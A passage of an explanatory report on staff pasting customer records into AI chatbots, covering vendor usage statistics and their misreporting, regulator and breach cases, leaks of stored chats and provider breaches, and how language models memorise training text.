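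Classifier errors could also account for the entire 2.6 per cent figure, since a few false alarms per hundred harmless prompts would be enough to produce it. Mireshghallah's team published the mistakes it found in its detector, but Harmonic's posts give no error rates.

While the rate for prompts fell, the sensitive share of uploaded files rose from 22 per cent in the spring to 26 per cent in the autumn. In the spring data, files accounted for only 13.9 per cent of all exposures but 75.3 per cent of those involving customer profiles. That fits the way sales staff work, since a customer list usually starts as a spreadsheet and can be uploaded in one step.

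### Personal and business accounts

A customer list pasted into a personal account normally has no processing contract behind it, so the type of account matters as much as the number of pastes. In LayerX's 2025 report, 82 per cent of pasting into AI tools was done through accounts that the employer doesn't manage. In its 2026 report, 47 per cent of conversations took place under personal identities. Of the conversations under a work email address, 14.39 per cent ran on a personal licence. Together, the two groups make up about 55 per cent of all conversations.

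Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), published after Akamai bought LayerX, at one point gives that 14.4 per cent as a share of all AI conversations at work. LayerX's own figures and the caption to Akamai's chart imply that the correct share is about 7.6 per cent.

Other security companies report lower shares for personal accounts. Cyberhaven found that 32.3 per cent of ChatGPT use went through personal accounts, about half of LayerX's figure for the same chatbot. In Harmonic's full-year data, 16.9 per cent of sensitive exposures went through personal free accounts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Cyberhaven measured use and Harmonic measured sensitive exposures. Shares will also differ greatly between companies that have bought ChatGPT for all staff and those that haven't.

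Sales and marketing staff seem to rely on personal accounts more than most. CIO Influence reports that in the 2026 study of session minutes, only 39 per cent of their AI use was on company plans, compared with 81 per cent for legal and governance teams. But Harmonic classified only 64.5 per cent of personal-account activity across all departments as business use.

### How 77 per cent pasting became 77 per cent leaking

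The most widely repeated number in this field comes from LayerX's 2025 report, and some of the confusion about it comes from the report's own wording. The summary says that 77 per cent of "users" paste data into AI tools, while a later page says "employees". The same report found that only 45 per cent of employees use AI at all, so the 77 per cent must refer to those who use it, or about 35 per cent of all employees.

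Most of what people paste is not personal data. LayerX says 22 per cent of those who paste have pasted personal or payment-card data. That works out to 17 per cent of AI users, or about 8 per cent of all employees. LayerX doesn't say how many people it monitored, so outsiders can't judge how precise these numbers are.

Some coverage correctly reported the figure as a share of AI users. Briefly's *Employees regularly paste company secrets into ChatGPT*, for example, excerpts a news story saying that 77 per cent of AI users had been pasting data into chatbots. Then, on 9 October 2025, eSecurity Planet published Underhill (2025), *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, but the article's text doesn't support its headline. The text gives 77 per cent as ChatGPT's share of access to online language models. It says that about 18 per cent of employees paste data into AI tools, and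 that slightly more than half of those pastes contain corporate information.

On those numbers, at most 18 per cent of employees could have leaked anything by pasting. That figure also conflicts with the 35 per cent implied by LayerX's report, perhaps because the two come from different periods. TechRepublic ran the same article by Underhill the next day. People Matters' *77% of employees share company secrets on ChatGPT* repeated the mistake, and its text again describes the 77 per cent as ChatGPT's share of access.

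### How growth in data became growth in sensitive data

In June 2026, Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reported that the amount of sensitive company data employees uploaded to AI tools had almost doubled, citing a 93 per cent increase from Zscaler. But in Zscaler's report, that figure is the growth in all data sent to AI applications, which reached 18,033 terabytes in 2025. The largest share, 3,615 terabytes, went to the writing assistant Grammarly, and much of that was presumably ordinary text.

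Infosecurity Magazine published Palmer's article but described the figure correctly in another piece, *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%*. Zscaler also described it correctly in its press release. The misreading may have started with Zscaler's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), a summary that prints the 93 per cent figure near a list of common types of sensitive data.

Zscaler has a separate measure of sensitive data, the number of times its software blocked a transfer that broke a client's rules. It counted 410 million such violations for ChatGPT, 99.3 per cent more than a year earlier. The headline's "double" is therefore about right for blocked transfers to ChatGPT, though Palmer derived it from a different number. But Zscaler also saw overall AI activity grow by 91 per cent, so staff may have used chatbots about twice as much and broken the rules at much the same rate.

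The total of 410 million is also hard to reconcile with an earlier Zscaler report. A rise of 99.3 per cent implies about 206 million violations for ChatGPT a year earlier, but Claremont Graduate University's *New Release* (2025), which summarises the earlier report, gives 4.2 million for AI applications in 2024. The two reports probably used different samples or counting rules. Either way, the raw totals are of little use to a company estimating its own risk.

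### What employees admit

Surveys can reach people whom security companies don't monitor, including staff who use a chatbot on their own phone. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, summarise a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58 per cent of employees regularly used AI tools for work. More people used free public tools (70 per cent) than tools supplied by their employer (42 per cent), and some used both. About 44 per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing when they used it.

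Those answers suggest that unapproved use is common, but an employee can break a policy without disclosing customer data, for example by using a banned chatbot to polish a speech. Canale and Soulis also cite a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, in which 52 per cent of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. People who hide their AI use from a manager may also understate it in a survey.

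The 2025–2026 cybersecurity attitudes survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe comes closer to the shop's situation. Two of its figures often appear together: 43 per cent share sensitive work information with AI tools, and 44 per cent share client data. The 44 per cent must be a share of the 43 per cent, because anyone who shares client data is also sharing sensitive work information. About 19 per cent of the people asked had therefore shared client data.

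A figure of 19 per cent and monitoring data in which customer records appear in well under 1 per cent of prompts can both be true of the same workplace, because one is a share of users and the other a share of prompts. A company with 100 AI users who each have 36 conversations of five prompts, close to LayerX's averages, would generate 18,000 prompts. If 19 of those users each paste client data four times, always in a new conversation, 76 prompts contain client data. Those prompts come from 19 per cent of users and make up 0.4 per cent of all prompts, and they appear in 2.1 per cent of conversations.

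### How common customer lists are

None of these measurements has a separate category for customer lists. "Client data" in a survey could be one client's name in a meeting note. LayerX found personal data in 5.81 per cent of conversations, but this includes employees' names and phone numbers as well as customer records. Zscaler says the names and national identifiers it blocked on their way to ChatGPT were "possibly customer records". Akamai includes customer lists as an example in a diagram of what employees might upload.

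Cyberhaven reports that sales data make up 14.5 per cent of what employees put into AI tools and nearly 30 per cent of what sales teams put in. These data could include price lists, proposals and forecasts as well as customer lists.

Harmonic's categories allow a rough estimate. In the autumn 2025 data, customer data made up 3 per cent of sensitive exposures, and "customer profiles" were 20 per cent of that. Bulk personal data was 3.3 per cent of another category, which made up 15 per cent of sensitive exposures. Together, customer profiles and bulk personal data come to about 1.1 per cent of sensitive exposures. If that share held throughout 2025, it would amount to some 6,300 cases, or one in every 3,500 prompts and uploads.

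That could be too low, because Harmonic may have filed some customer lists under other headings. A more generous estimate would include all 85,049 cases outside its three largest groups (code, legal and business content, and financial data). It would also include 18,989 cases of sales pipeline data, which Harmonic counts as financial but which could also contain customer lists. The total is about 104,000 cases, or one in 216 prompts and uploads, but it includes many things that aren't customer lists, such as employee records and passwords.

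The two estimates give about 5 and 83 cases for the imaginary company with 18,000 prompts. A case may be a single customer's profile or a file with 2,000 rows, and Harmonic's figures don't separate marketing email from other uses. Harmonic says customer-data incidents typically came from sales or support staff who wanted help with drafting or translation.

Both estimates cover companies that pay for monitoring, and LayerX says its clients are all large organisations. Small shops and sole traders may behave differently. They are less likely to have a business account or an IT department, and the person pasting the list is often the owner.

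## Incident reports and regulators' findings

Monitoring figures count pastes into chatbots but don't show what happens to the records afterwards. A breach report covers a single incident and usually gives the cause, the number of people affected and the organisation's response. But an incident is reported only if somebody notices it and thinks it serious enough.

### Denmark's 77 notifications

From the start of 2024 to October 2026, Denmark's data-protection regulator, Datatilsynet, received at least 77 notifications of breaches in which staff had shared people's data with AI services such as ChatGPT, 49 of them in 2026. B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026) reports these figures, citing documents that the broadcaster TV 2 obtained from the regulator. That is about five notifications a month in 2026, compared with just over one a month in the previous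 two years. Some of the increase must come from wider use of chatbots, and some may come from organisations learning that pasting personal data into a chatbot can be a breach.

The data included names, national identity numbers and health details. In one case an employee of an after-school club gave ChatGPT photographs of the children to make "funny football pictures" for the World Cup. Computerworld's *Persondata*, a Danish news page, has a headline about someone who broke guidelines by typing prison inmates' details into ChatGPT. Neither case involved selling anything, but the club employee, much like the coffee shop, wanted to get a small creative job done quickly.

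Datatilsynet published its conclusions on 1 December 2026. According to its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), both public authorities and private companies had sent notifications. B.T. describes the 77 notifications as coming from public employees, so the count may exclude those from private companies.

Some employees had used a chatbot their employer prohibited. Others had used a permitted chatbot but entered personal data against the rules. The organisations reported both as breaches, and the Dutch regulator also treats them as breaches. However, the Danish notice concerns AI services open to anyone on the internet, so it doesn't establish whether pasting personal data into a business account against the rules is also a breach when a processing contract covers the account.

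Most of the organisations had written guidelines and tried to make staff aware of them. Datatilsynet concluded that such measures are often not enough on their own. It will now expect organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical measures where possible, and to check that their measures work, for example by logging staff's use of AI and making spot checks.

The notifications are good evidence that rules fail, but they can't show how often. Datatilsynet heard only from organisations whose staff broke the guidelines, because the others had nothing to report. If every organisation had technical measures, it would likewise hear only from those where the measures failed.

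### The Kerteminde case

In June 2026, after press coverage, the regulator also opened a case on its own initiative about Kerteminde, a municipality on the island of Funen. It asked how far the municipality used AI to process personal data, including for preparing cases and writing texts, and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. It also asked how Kerteminde dealt with the risk that staff would ignore its guidelines.

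Kerteminde had already limited general access to AI on its computers to one tool, made an overall assessment of that tool's risks, and told staff not to use it for casework or personal data. It had also considered that staff might break this rule or use unapproved tools. Datatilsynet still reminded Kerteminde of the need for suitable measures, including technical ones if necessary, because instructions and bans are generally not enough to protect people's rights. The regulator then closed the case without further action. It took no position on the rest of the risk assessment, so other organisations can't treat the closure as approval of Kerteminde's approach.

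A shop that buys one chatbot and tells staff never to enter customer data would be in a similar position to Kerteminde. Because it handles far less sensitive information than a municipality, it could argue that simpler measures are proportionate. But it could no longer assume that a regulator will require only a written ban.

### Bee Cheng Hiang's marketing email

The published case closest to a marketing campaign comes from Singapore. On 25 April 2026, the food company Bee Cheng Hiang sent marketing emails to more than 95,000 customers in batches of 1,000, and everyone in a batch could see the others' email addresses. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) gives a detailed account based on the findings of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) and its answers to The Straits Times.

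An employee asked a generative AI tool for a program to send a "mass e-mail using a local list" in batches. The request didn't mention hiding customers' email addresses from each other, and the tool wrote code that addressed each message to a whole batch. Correct code, which would have sent each customer a separate message, would have looked the same except for the position of a couple of brackets.

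Misplaced brackets in code can expose recipients' email addresses to each other. Many programming languages use square brackets to mark a list. In a simplified example, a program sends one message to each list of recipients. Given [Maria, Jonas, Amélie], it sends a single message on which all three can see each other's addresses. Given [Maria], [Jonas], [Amélie], it sends three messages with one recipient each. Both versions run without an error and reach all three people.

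The PDPC stated that no AI-powered process had managed, processed or generated the addresses. The employee had asked the AI tool for code instead of pasting in the list, so the provider never received the addresses. But the faulty code disclosed each address to as many as 999 strangers, whereas pasting the list would have disclosed it only to the provider.

Sending a test email to at least two addresses and reading it would have revealed the mistake. The employee checked the program's activity logs but didn't read the test email, and a log of successful deliveries looks the same whether or not recipients can see each other's addresses. Nobody else reviewed the work. The company was using generative AI in its operations for the first time and had no policy on its use.

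After confirming the error, Bee Cheng Hiang stopped the mailing, corrected the code and told all the affected customers. It notified the PDPC on 27 April, two days after the emails went out. The commission found no evidence that anyone had misused the addresses. On 2 September it accepted a voluntary undertaking from the company, although the law allows fines of up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. PDPC's *Undertakings* describes an undertaking as a way for an organisation that may have broken the law to carry out a plan to fix the breach and any systemic weaknesses.

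Two employees now check every bulk email before it goes out. The company also promised training, test emails to dummy accounts, an independent technical review of AI-written code that involves personal data, and an automatic block on mass emails with several addresses in one field. The block looks like the most reliable of these because it would have stopped the April mailing regardless of who wrote the code or how carefully they tested it.

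The PDPC attributed the breach to human error, not to a malfunction of the AI tool. This is partly fair, since the employee didn't ask for the addresses to be hidden, but a competent programmer given the same request would probably have hidden them anyway, or at least asked whether to.

People made mistakes with personal data in email long before they used AI to write it. DPEX Network's *Voluntary undertakings*, a guide to the Singapore procedure, opens its examples with an employee who emails 3,000 people and puts their addresses in the wrong field. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd* describes another case, in which an employee who had attended data-protection training sent an email that the company tried and failed to recall. The company had no process for checking addresses before sending. The PDPC remarked that organisations "cannot merely rely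 on the diligence of individual employees", and Datatilsynet later reached a similar conclusion about chatbots.

AI probably changed who at Bee Cheng Hiang could write such a program. Before, an employee who couldn't write one would have had to ask a programmer or use newsletter software, which normally sends each customer a separate message. With an AI tool, the same employee could produce working code without knowing what to check in it.

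### Patients' and flood victims' spreadsheets

An employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a hospital in Baltimore, uploaded a spreadsheet of patient data to a public AI tool that the hospital hadn't approved. The hospital notified 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). It may have included patients' names, treatment dates, record numbers, medications and healthcare providers' names, but not Social Security numbers or financial details. The hospital discovered the upload during an internal review and began mailing letters on 22 October. That was at most about seven weeks after the upload, because the spreadsheet included data from September.

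The hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the uploaded file, and asked the AI company to delete the information. The hospital also repeated its training on unapproved tools and offered patients a year of free credit monitoring. The monitoring can alert patients if someone opens a loan in their name, but it doesn't protect against a stranger learning what medication they take.

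Loma Linda University Health (2026), another American hospital group, disclosed a similar incident that summer. Someone had accidentally uploaded a file to an external AI platform on 25 May, during an approved research study. The file may have contained record numbers, birth dates and limited information about orthopaedic care. The group asked the platform to delete the file and posted a public notice on 27 July.

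The people affected in the New South Wales case waited much longer to find out. After severe floods in 2022, the Australian state set up the Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program, which offers to buy flood-prone homes or help pay to rebuild or protect them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor working for the state's Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about applicants to ChatGPT, which the authority hadn't approved. Dissent (2025) pointed out in *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims’ data to ChatGPT* that the authority made this public on 6 October, more than six months later and on a public holiday.

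The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. In its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the NSW Reconstruction Authority estimated that the breach might affect up to 3,000 people, and attributed the delay to the time it needed to review every row and notify the right people. The final number was 2,031, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The row count is therefore about six times the number of people affected.

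The data included contact details, birth dates and sensitive health information, but no bank details or passport numbers. The authority found no evidence that any of it was publicly available or that a third party had accessed it. "Third party" here must exclude OpenAI, which had already received the file. The state's cybersecurity agency searched the internet and the dark web, which can find copies that someone has published or put up for sale, but not a copy that a provider still holds.

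If the contractor used a consumer account and deleted the chat between mid-May and late September 2025, the American court order in the New York Times case would have required OpenAI to keep it longer than usual. The later exclusion for European chats wouldn't have covered Australian ones.

An independent review recommended stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular data security checks. The authority has since introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its main systems, including its grants management system. A similar limit could help a business that keeps customer records in a sales database, because an employee has to export the list before uploading it as a spreadsheet.

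### A bank's customer records

Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, learned on 5 May 2026 that someone had used an unauthorised AI application to process confidential customer information. The data included names, Social Security numbers and birth dates, according to the law firm WSGR. The bank hasn't disclosed how many customers were affected or which application was used.

The bank's parent company, CB Financial Services, described it as "an internal incident" in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. CB judged the incident material on 7 May because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, and the filing became public on 11 May. According to WSGR, this was the first such filing about unauthorised use of AI.

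The incident hadn't interrupted any service, and the company didn't expect it to have a material effect on its finances. Several consumer law firms still announced investigations. WSGR presumes that an employee was trying to handle customer information more efficiently. That could have meant anything from drafting letters to checking loan applications, so the case can't count as an example of marketing.

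In the incident most similar to pasting in a customer list, an employee of a Dutch telecommunications company entered a file of customer addresses into a chatbot. The Dutch regulator didn't name the company or explain what the employee wanted the chatbot to do.

### No known penalty for a pasted marketing list

As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have published a penalty against a company for pasting a customer list into a chatbot to write marketing email. Such a penalty may exist, since regulators publish decisions in many languages and don't publish all of them, but a fine for something so common would probably have attracted attention.

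Employees probably do paste customer records into chatbots to write marketing email. The lower estimate from Harmonic Security's monitoring data was about 6,300 customer profiles and bulk personal files in 2025. Harmonic's software blocked some of these, and employees had many purposes besides marketing. But if even one in a hundred was a marketing list that reached a provider, that would be about 60 in one year among one security company's clients.

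A more likely explanation is that nobody finds out. Bee Cheng Hiang's mistake was visible to every customer who looked at the list of recipients. If the coffee shop pastes Maria's row into ChatGPT, she receives an email about grinders that looks like one written by hand. She has no reason to complain, so the regulator has no complaint to investigate. The employee may be the only person in the shop who knows, and surveys suggest that many employees hide their use of AI.

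Even when a business finds out about a paste, it may have no duty to report it. A list of names and coffee purchases may fall below the GDPR's risk threshold, and under the Dutch test a paste that the owner allowed isn't a breach. American state laws usually require notification only when a breach exposes particular kinds of data, such as a name with a Social Security number. Community Bank's records would meet that condition, but an ordinary customer list with names, email addresses and purchases generally wouldn't.

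The reporting threshold may also explain the difference in reported AI-related breaches between Denmark and Singapore, which have similar populations. Singapore's PDPC said that Bee Cheng Hiang's was the first such breach reported to it. Danish organisations report under the GDPR's lower threshold, whereas Singapore requires a report only when a breach is likely to cause significant harm or affects at least 500 people. A school in Singapore that put a few photographs into ChatGPT might therefore not have to report it.

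But the threshold can't fully explain the absence of reports, because an unauthorised paste of the coffee shop's 2,000 records would exceed Singapore's threshold of 500 people. Either no business there had discovered such a paste by the end of September 2026, or those that had didn't consider it a reportable breach or chose not to report it. A business has to weigh the penalty for not reporting against the embarrassment of telling thousands of customers, and it may think the breach is unlikely to be discovered.

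Survey figures also suggest that notifications miss most incidents. In the cybersecurity attitudes survey, about 19 per cent of respondents had shared client data with AI tools. At that rate, 1,900 of every 10,000 office workers in Denmark would have done so, while the TV 2 documents show 49 notifications in 2026. The survey doesn't measure unlawful sharing, and many of the 1,900 would have had permission or used a business account, but the gap is too large for the notifications to serve even as a rough count of incidents.

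Regulators seldom seem to impose a fine even when they learn of a case. Datatilsynet closed the Kerteminde case with a reminder, and the PDPC accepted an undertaking. A regulator can reasonably prefer a repair plan to a fine for a first mistake by an employee who meant no harm. The lack of published penalties is therefore weak evidence that the practice is legal.

### Why public bodies and hospitals dominate the record

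Most of the cases became public because the organisation had a particular duty to be open about them:

| Case | People affected | How the public learned of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish notifications | Not published | TV 2 requested documents from the regulator | General warning from the regulator |
| Bee Cheng Hiang | Over 95,000 | The company told customers; the regulator published details | Undertaking |
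| Johns Hopkins Bayview | 3,182 | Letters to patients | Staff training and credit monitoring |
| Loma Linda | Not published | Notice from the hospital group | Review of policies and training |
| New South Wales | 2,031 | Statement by the authority | Independent review and new controls |
| Community Bank | Not published | Filing with the SEC | Law firms investigating possible claims |

American hospitals must tell patients when they improperly disclose their medical information, and must report larger breaches to the federal health department, which publishes them. Becker's Hospital Review's *311,760 patients affected by data breach at Brown University Health practice* describes a case unrelated to chatbots in which the hospital group submitted its notice in July and the department posted it in August. There is no comparable public register for a coffee shop that leaks a list of purchases.

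Public bodies also face scrutiny from journalists, who can request their documents. Press coverage led directly to the Kerteminde investigation. Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (November 2026) reported that two more Danish authorities would have to answer questions about data protection and employees' rights in their use of AI. Private businesses generally aren't subject to freedom-of-information requests, and local newspapers have little reason to ask a shop how it writes its newsletter.

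Hospitals and public bodies may have to report even a small upload, because a single row can combine a name with an illness or a national identity number. The same applies to banks, and a bank with a listed parent company may also have to inform investors.

Whether an incident is recorded also depends on whether the organisation has rules and the means to enforce them. Johns Hopkins had a list of approved tools and an internal review that discovered the upload, and most of the organisations that reported to Datatilsynet had guidelines for their staff. An organisation with no AI policy may never classify a paste as a breach, and one that keeps no logs may never discover it. Some organisations may therefore appear in the record because they were more careful than others.

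Sales and marketing staff seem to use personal chatbot accounts more than most other staff, and a sole trader who pastes a customer list into one has no colleague to notice. If no customer complains, the incident won't appear in any breach register. These cases therefore don't show that hospitals are more likely than shops to give away their records.

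## Leaks of stored chats and experiments on extracting training data

Once an employee has pasted the coffee shop's customer list into a chatbot, strangers could obtain data from it in two ways. They could get the stored conversation, which contains every row exactly as pasted. Or, if the provider trained a model on the conversation, they could get the model to repeat part of it. The large majority of documented leaks involve stored conversations, although warnings about chatbots often focus on the model.

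### Open storage at chatbot apps

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that passes users' requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models, had left 17.6 million files open to anyone on the internet. Most of the data by volume was images, video and audio, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs. The logs contained users' prompts and the models' replies, and some included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. Another 26,000 ZIP archives held conversation data and files users had attached to their chats, which could include customer spreadsheets.

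The files were in a Microsoft Azure storage bucket, a rented online folder, which 302.ai had probably left open by accident. There is no sign of a breach at the companies whose models 302.ai offers. Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

The files went offline after Cybernews researchers contacted the company. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied them, but this is only mildly reassuring, because an outside researcher usually can't see who else has downloaded files from an open bucket.

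In February 2026 a researcher who goes by Harry found that he could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. He extracted a million of the messages to analyse. The app's developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, the Google platform that stored its data, so almost anyone could register as an "authenticated" user and read complete chat histories. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that the same error exposed users of Codeway's other apps.

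Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025) describes a third open server, which belonged to the developer Vyro AI and was leaking 116 gigabytes of live logs from three apps. The logs included authentication tokens, which can give an intruder access to a user's account. The intruder might then read older chats that weren't in the logs.

### Theft from companies that run models

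Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos tested whether anyone was reading prompts without permission. It sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing web links and login keys used nowhere else. The keys were real but opened only empty Amazon cloud accounts. If someone tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read.

Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the test uncovered breaches at three providers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that none of them knew until Dragos told them. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

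In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the provider had rejected some of the requests whose keys were stolen, so no model processed them. Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests as they arrived. If so, a zero-retention agreement would not have helped, because they had the text before the provider could discard it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests did carry a zero-retention setting.

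Sellers on one marketplace for access to AI models offered low prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent, without having to break in. Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half the prompts sent to its models. Someone posted one of those links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

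OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, removed three of them after the findings. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that one company, MiniMax, then admitted that its security system had extracted links from some zero-retention requests and opened some of them. MiniMax says it found no other sign that prompts had reached third parties.

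The test probably missed some thefts, because it could detect a thief only if they used a key or link, not if they just copied a customer list. Three breaches are also too few to estimate the probability of a breach at any particular provider, and most of these findings concern resellers and companies that host other firms' models. An employee who pastes the list directly into ChatGPT avoids those companies, but one who uses an email-writing tool may not know where the text goes.

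A theft that became public in November affected ordinary office users. Notion, which makes note-taking software, had been sending chats from its AI assistant to Fireworks AI for analysis. Criminals broke into Fireworks twice in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The stolen data included Notion chat transcripts, though Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that less than 1 per cent of customer workspaces were affected.

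Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep the data. Notion found during its investigation that Fireworks had kept it, according to *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026). In its own notice, Fireworks doesn't mention Notion and says its service for running models was unaffected and stores no data by default, which is hard to reconcile with Notion's account.

Notion says most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. If the coffee shop's list had been among them, the thieves might not have known which shop it belonged to, but they would still have had Maria's name and email address and known about her husband's surgery.

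### Shared links in search results

When a user creates a share link, the chatbot puts a copy of the conversation on a web page that anyone with the address can open. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, but many probably didn't understand what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option within days, acknowledging that it made accidental sharing too easy. By then one researcher had saved nearly 100,000 shared chats.

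A month later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Users had pressed a share button without any warning that search engines would list the page, so xAI was more clearly at fault than OpenAI had been.

Shared chats appeared in search results again in July 2026, affecting users of Claude. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* counted at least 200 conversations in Google's results, while Staunstrup (2026), in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, writes of thousands. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026) reports that some contained login keys and details of cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has since fixed the problem, according to Staunstrup.

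A shop employee who wants a colleague to check the winter newsletter could easily make this mistake by sending a share link to the chat, which also contains the customer list. None of the published counts of indexed chats mentions a customer list, but nobody appears to have searched for one systematically.

### Browser extensions and the 2023 bug

A browser extension with permission to read a web page can copy what an employee types into a chatbot before the browser encrypts it. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy extension with six million Chrome users and a "Featured" badge in Google's store, had been collecting conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots since an update that July. It collected them even when the VPN was off, and its maker shared the data with an affiliated data broker.

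Around the same time, another security company, OX Security, found two extensions with a combined 900,000 users that posed as AI assistants and sent ChatGPT and DeepSeek chats to the attackers' server every thirty minutes. A business account does not prevent this, because the extension reads the page on the employee's computer. The chatbot's provider may never find out.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of strangers' chats in their own history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023) traced the problem to a bug in an open-source library that managed connections to a temporary data store. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next user. A change OpenAI made that day caused a surge in cancellations.

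The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to another user who was active at about the same time. If the shop's employee had pasted the list as the opening message, another user could have seen it. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four card digits of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

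| Leak | Main fault | What outsiders could read | Evidence that they read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302.ai, 2026 | The service | Chats and attached files | None found |
| Chat & Ask AI, 2026 | The app's developer | Full chat histories | A researcher took a sample |
| Providers in Dragos's test, 2026 | Intruders, and weak security at the providers | Whole prompts | Attackers used the planted keys |
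| Notion and Fireworks, 2026 | Intruders, and data Fireworks had promised not to keep | Chat transcripts | Criminals took them |
| Shared links, 2025 and 2026 | The chatbot companies, and users who misunderstood sharing | Whole conversations | Journalists and researchers read them |
| Browser extensions, 2025 | The extensions' makers | Prompts and replies | The extensions sent them out |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI, through a library bug | Chat titles, perhaps first messages, some billing details | Users saw other people's titles |

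### How a model memorises text

During training, software gives a model a passage, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the real one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the real token slightly more likely. This doesn't create a searchable archive of the training data, and it mostly teaches general patterns. But training can also store specific details in the parameters, which is called memorisation. No general pattern predicts that Maria Keller's birthday is 14 May, for example, so a model can reliably give the date only if it has memorised it.

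*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) tests for memorization by splitting a passage from the training data into an opening of *k* tokens and the text *s* that follows. The text *s* is extractable if the model, given only the opening and choosing the most likely token at every step, produces *s* exactly.

Small gains in certainty make a large difference. The probability that a model generates a whole string is the product of its probabilities for each token:

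*P*(*s*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Maria's row has about 45 tokens. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, it would produce the full row about once in 35 trillion attempts. At 0.9 per token, it would produce the row about once in 115 attempts, and at 0.99, in about 64 per cent of attempts.

A model is more likely to reproduce a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy adjusts the model's parameters in the same direction. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a sequence appearing ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once.

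Larger models also memorise more. In Carlini and Ippolito's experiments, a tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share of test passages by about 19 percentage points. Models also completed more passages when given a longer opening. A model with six billion parameters completed 33 per cent of the passages from a 50-token opening and 65 per cent from a 450-token opening. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages, so these percentages do not apply to training text as a whole.

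Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, carries a higher risk of memorisation. Developers often run the dataset through the model several times, and little later training follows to weaken what the model has stored. A model fine-tuned on a company's own sales emails would be much more likely to memorise them than a provider's model would be to memorise one chat mixed into a huge general dataset.

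A model's size also limits how much it can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter for the type of model tested. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters could store at most 3.6 gigabytes, while a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 60 terabytes of text, so the model can't store most passages word for word. Repeated passages and unusual ones are the most likely to be stored, and a customer record is unusual but rarely repeated.

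That could change if the employee pasted the same list for a newsletter every month, because Maria's details would then appear in at least twelve conversations a year. However, the provider might remove near-duplicates before training.

### What extraction experiments have recovered

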